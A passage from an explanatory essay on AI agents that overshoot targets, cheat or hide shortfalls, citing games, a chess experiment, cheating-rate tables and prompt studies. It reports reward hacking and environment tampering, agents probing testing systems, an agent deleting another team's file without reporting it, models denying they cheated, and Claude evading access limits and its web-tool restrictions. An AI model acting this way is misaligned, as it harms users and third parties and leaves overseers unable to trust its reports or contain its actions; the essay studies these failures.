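- **Self-imitation.** A language model predicts what comes next in a text, so after many steps it may continue the pattern of its own recent answers instead of following the instructions.
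- **A habit of maximising.** When unsure, the model may fall back on the assumption that more reward is always better, which is common in reinforcement learning.
- **Adding up goals.** If developers train a model on a weighted sum of several scores, neglecting one goal can be the best way to raise the sum. The model may carry that habit into tasks where balance matters.
- **Drift in the model's internal state.** Long, repetitive tasks may push it towards erratic behaviour, somewhat as boredom or tiredness does in people.

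Self-imitation best explains the run with steadily growing additions. The series 15, 20, 25, 30 is easy to continue, and a model that continued it would behave as GPT-4o mini did. A habit of maximising explains the run less well, because the runaway actions lowered the model's rewards. Bostrom's paperclip maker recounts its clips because recounting raises its expected score, whereas GPT-4o mini was losing over 100,000 points a step and could see the losses. A strict optimiser of the stated rewards would have stopped, although the behaviour looks like runaway optimisation.

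Researchers could test the self-imitation theory by hiding the history and showing the model only the current levels, which are enough to play well. If the drift disappeared, the model's earlier answers would be the likely cause.

The setting is very simple, which makes the failures easy to see but limits what they imply. Both were small models from 2024, and the researchers ran only ten games per model for each task. The models also had to answer with numbers alone. An agent that can write and run code could hold any number of levels steady with a one-line rule that adds whatever is missing and otherwise adds nothing. Software that recalculates the target after each step, as aspiration-based designs do, wouldn't depend on the model's memory of its task.

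### When the full result is out of reach

An agent that can't deliver everything its user asked for can hand over what it has and report the shortfall. It can also satisfy the check in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, which AI researchers call reward hacking. Palisade Research's chess experiment with OpenAI's o3 is an extreme case because an honest win was practically impossible. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that in the latest version of the study, o3 won no games fairly and hacked the environment in 88% of its runs, while the older o1-preview tried to in 36% of 123 runs.

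Models differ greatly in how often they cheat on more ordinary tasks. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives results for most of the tracker's 20 models.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
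|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary the agent should have respected, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The agent met its numerical target, which did not account for the other team's need for the file.

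The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, but small differences mean little. Faisal gives a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. A model that can do most tasks properly also has less reason to cheat than one that keeps falling short, so the differences may partly reflect ability rather than restraint. The rates also don't show what the honest agents did when they fell short, such as whether they clearly reported a partial result.

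Other evidence suggests that agents often hide the shortfall. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. A user who would happily have accepted 99 units out of 100 can be lenient about the shortfall only if the agent tells her about it.

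Agents have also gone too far on real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of conduct by its Claude models. Claude got around restrictions by reaching data that required a fee or an access token and by evading the limits of its own web tool. It also exploited a basic software flaw and submitted a sensitive form that it should have left alone. An agent that treated "this page is not available to me" as an acceptable outcome would have stopped and reported the obstacle.

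Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The cases are failures, so they don't show how often Claude meets a restriction and stops.

When Anthropic assessed more serious cybersecurity incidents, it identified "recklessness" as a recurring problem, meaning a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. It also found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was acting on the real internet. This complicates the finding of recklessness, because an agent that believes it is in a simulation may think its actions can't hurt anyone.

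Users report similar behaviour. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. An AI classifier sorted them into overlapping categories, the largest of which was "overeagerness", at 43.4%, compared with 6.0% for reward hacking. The classifier rated 40.7% of the incidents as doing no real damage and 3.4% as severe. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people are more likely to post about an agent that deleted their files than about one that stopped slightly early. The published categories don't include stopping too soon, so the collection can't show whether that is more common than overeagerness.

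### Do instructions help?

Instructions reduce cheating considerably, but they don't eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity exercises, which an agent passes by finding a hidden piece of text. The agent was supposed to find the text by solving the exercise, but it could also look for a published solution online or search the testing system for the answer. Each model attempted each exercise under three versions of the prompt, and the researchers audited all 1,518 attempts.

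With no instruction about cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating. The honest success rate was therefore

0.415 × (1 − 0.371) ≈ 26.1%

One version of the prompt told the model to solve the exercise legitimately and not to search the internet for the answer. The tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest version, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure.

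Eight models still passed some exercises by cheating. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the testing system, which suggests that some agents looked for another shortcut when the obvious one was closed. Four models cheated more under the stricter wording. This may be partly chance, because each model had only 23 attempts with each prompt, so one or two extra cases would noticeably change its rate.

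A list of forbidden methods can't cover shortcuts that nobody has thought of. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) planted shortcuts in command-line and programming tasks, so that software could detect when an agent used one, and varied how much the prompt revealed about the shortcuts. This tests whether a general request for honest work also prevents kinds of cheating that it doesn't mention.

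Forbidding a method does not tell an agent what shortfall is acceptable. Under the milder prompt in Kouremetis's test, the model "must solve this challenge legitimately", which rules out some methods but still requires success. An agent with no legitimate solution can follow this restriction only by failing the task. A user who would accept a partial answer could say so, for example by asking for as many correct items as the agent can find and a list of those it couldn't.

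The games in *BioBlue* come closer to testing instructions about acceptable error. The prompt specified a penalty-free range around the target, and the models mostly respected it with one quantity but sometimes ignored it with two. In the game with two growing totals, Pihlakas and Kuriakose also tried adding a sentence saying that balancing them was beneficial, which improved performance but didn't eliminate the failures. In one run with the added sentence, GPT-4o mini began by giving five units to each total, then shifted one more unit to the second at each step. From step 6 until the end, it gave all ten units to the second total, and the final totals were 125 and 1,105.

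Ordinary software can enforce a limit that a model stops following. It could reject any addition to a level that is already above its target, or end a run once the agent has delivered 100 units. This works only if the agent can't alter the count, because otherwise it may record 100 units without delivering any.
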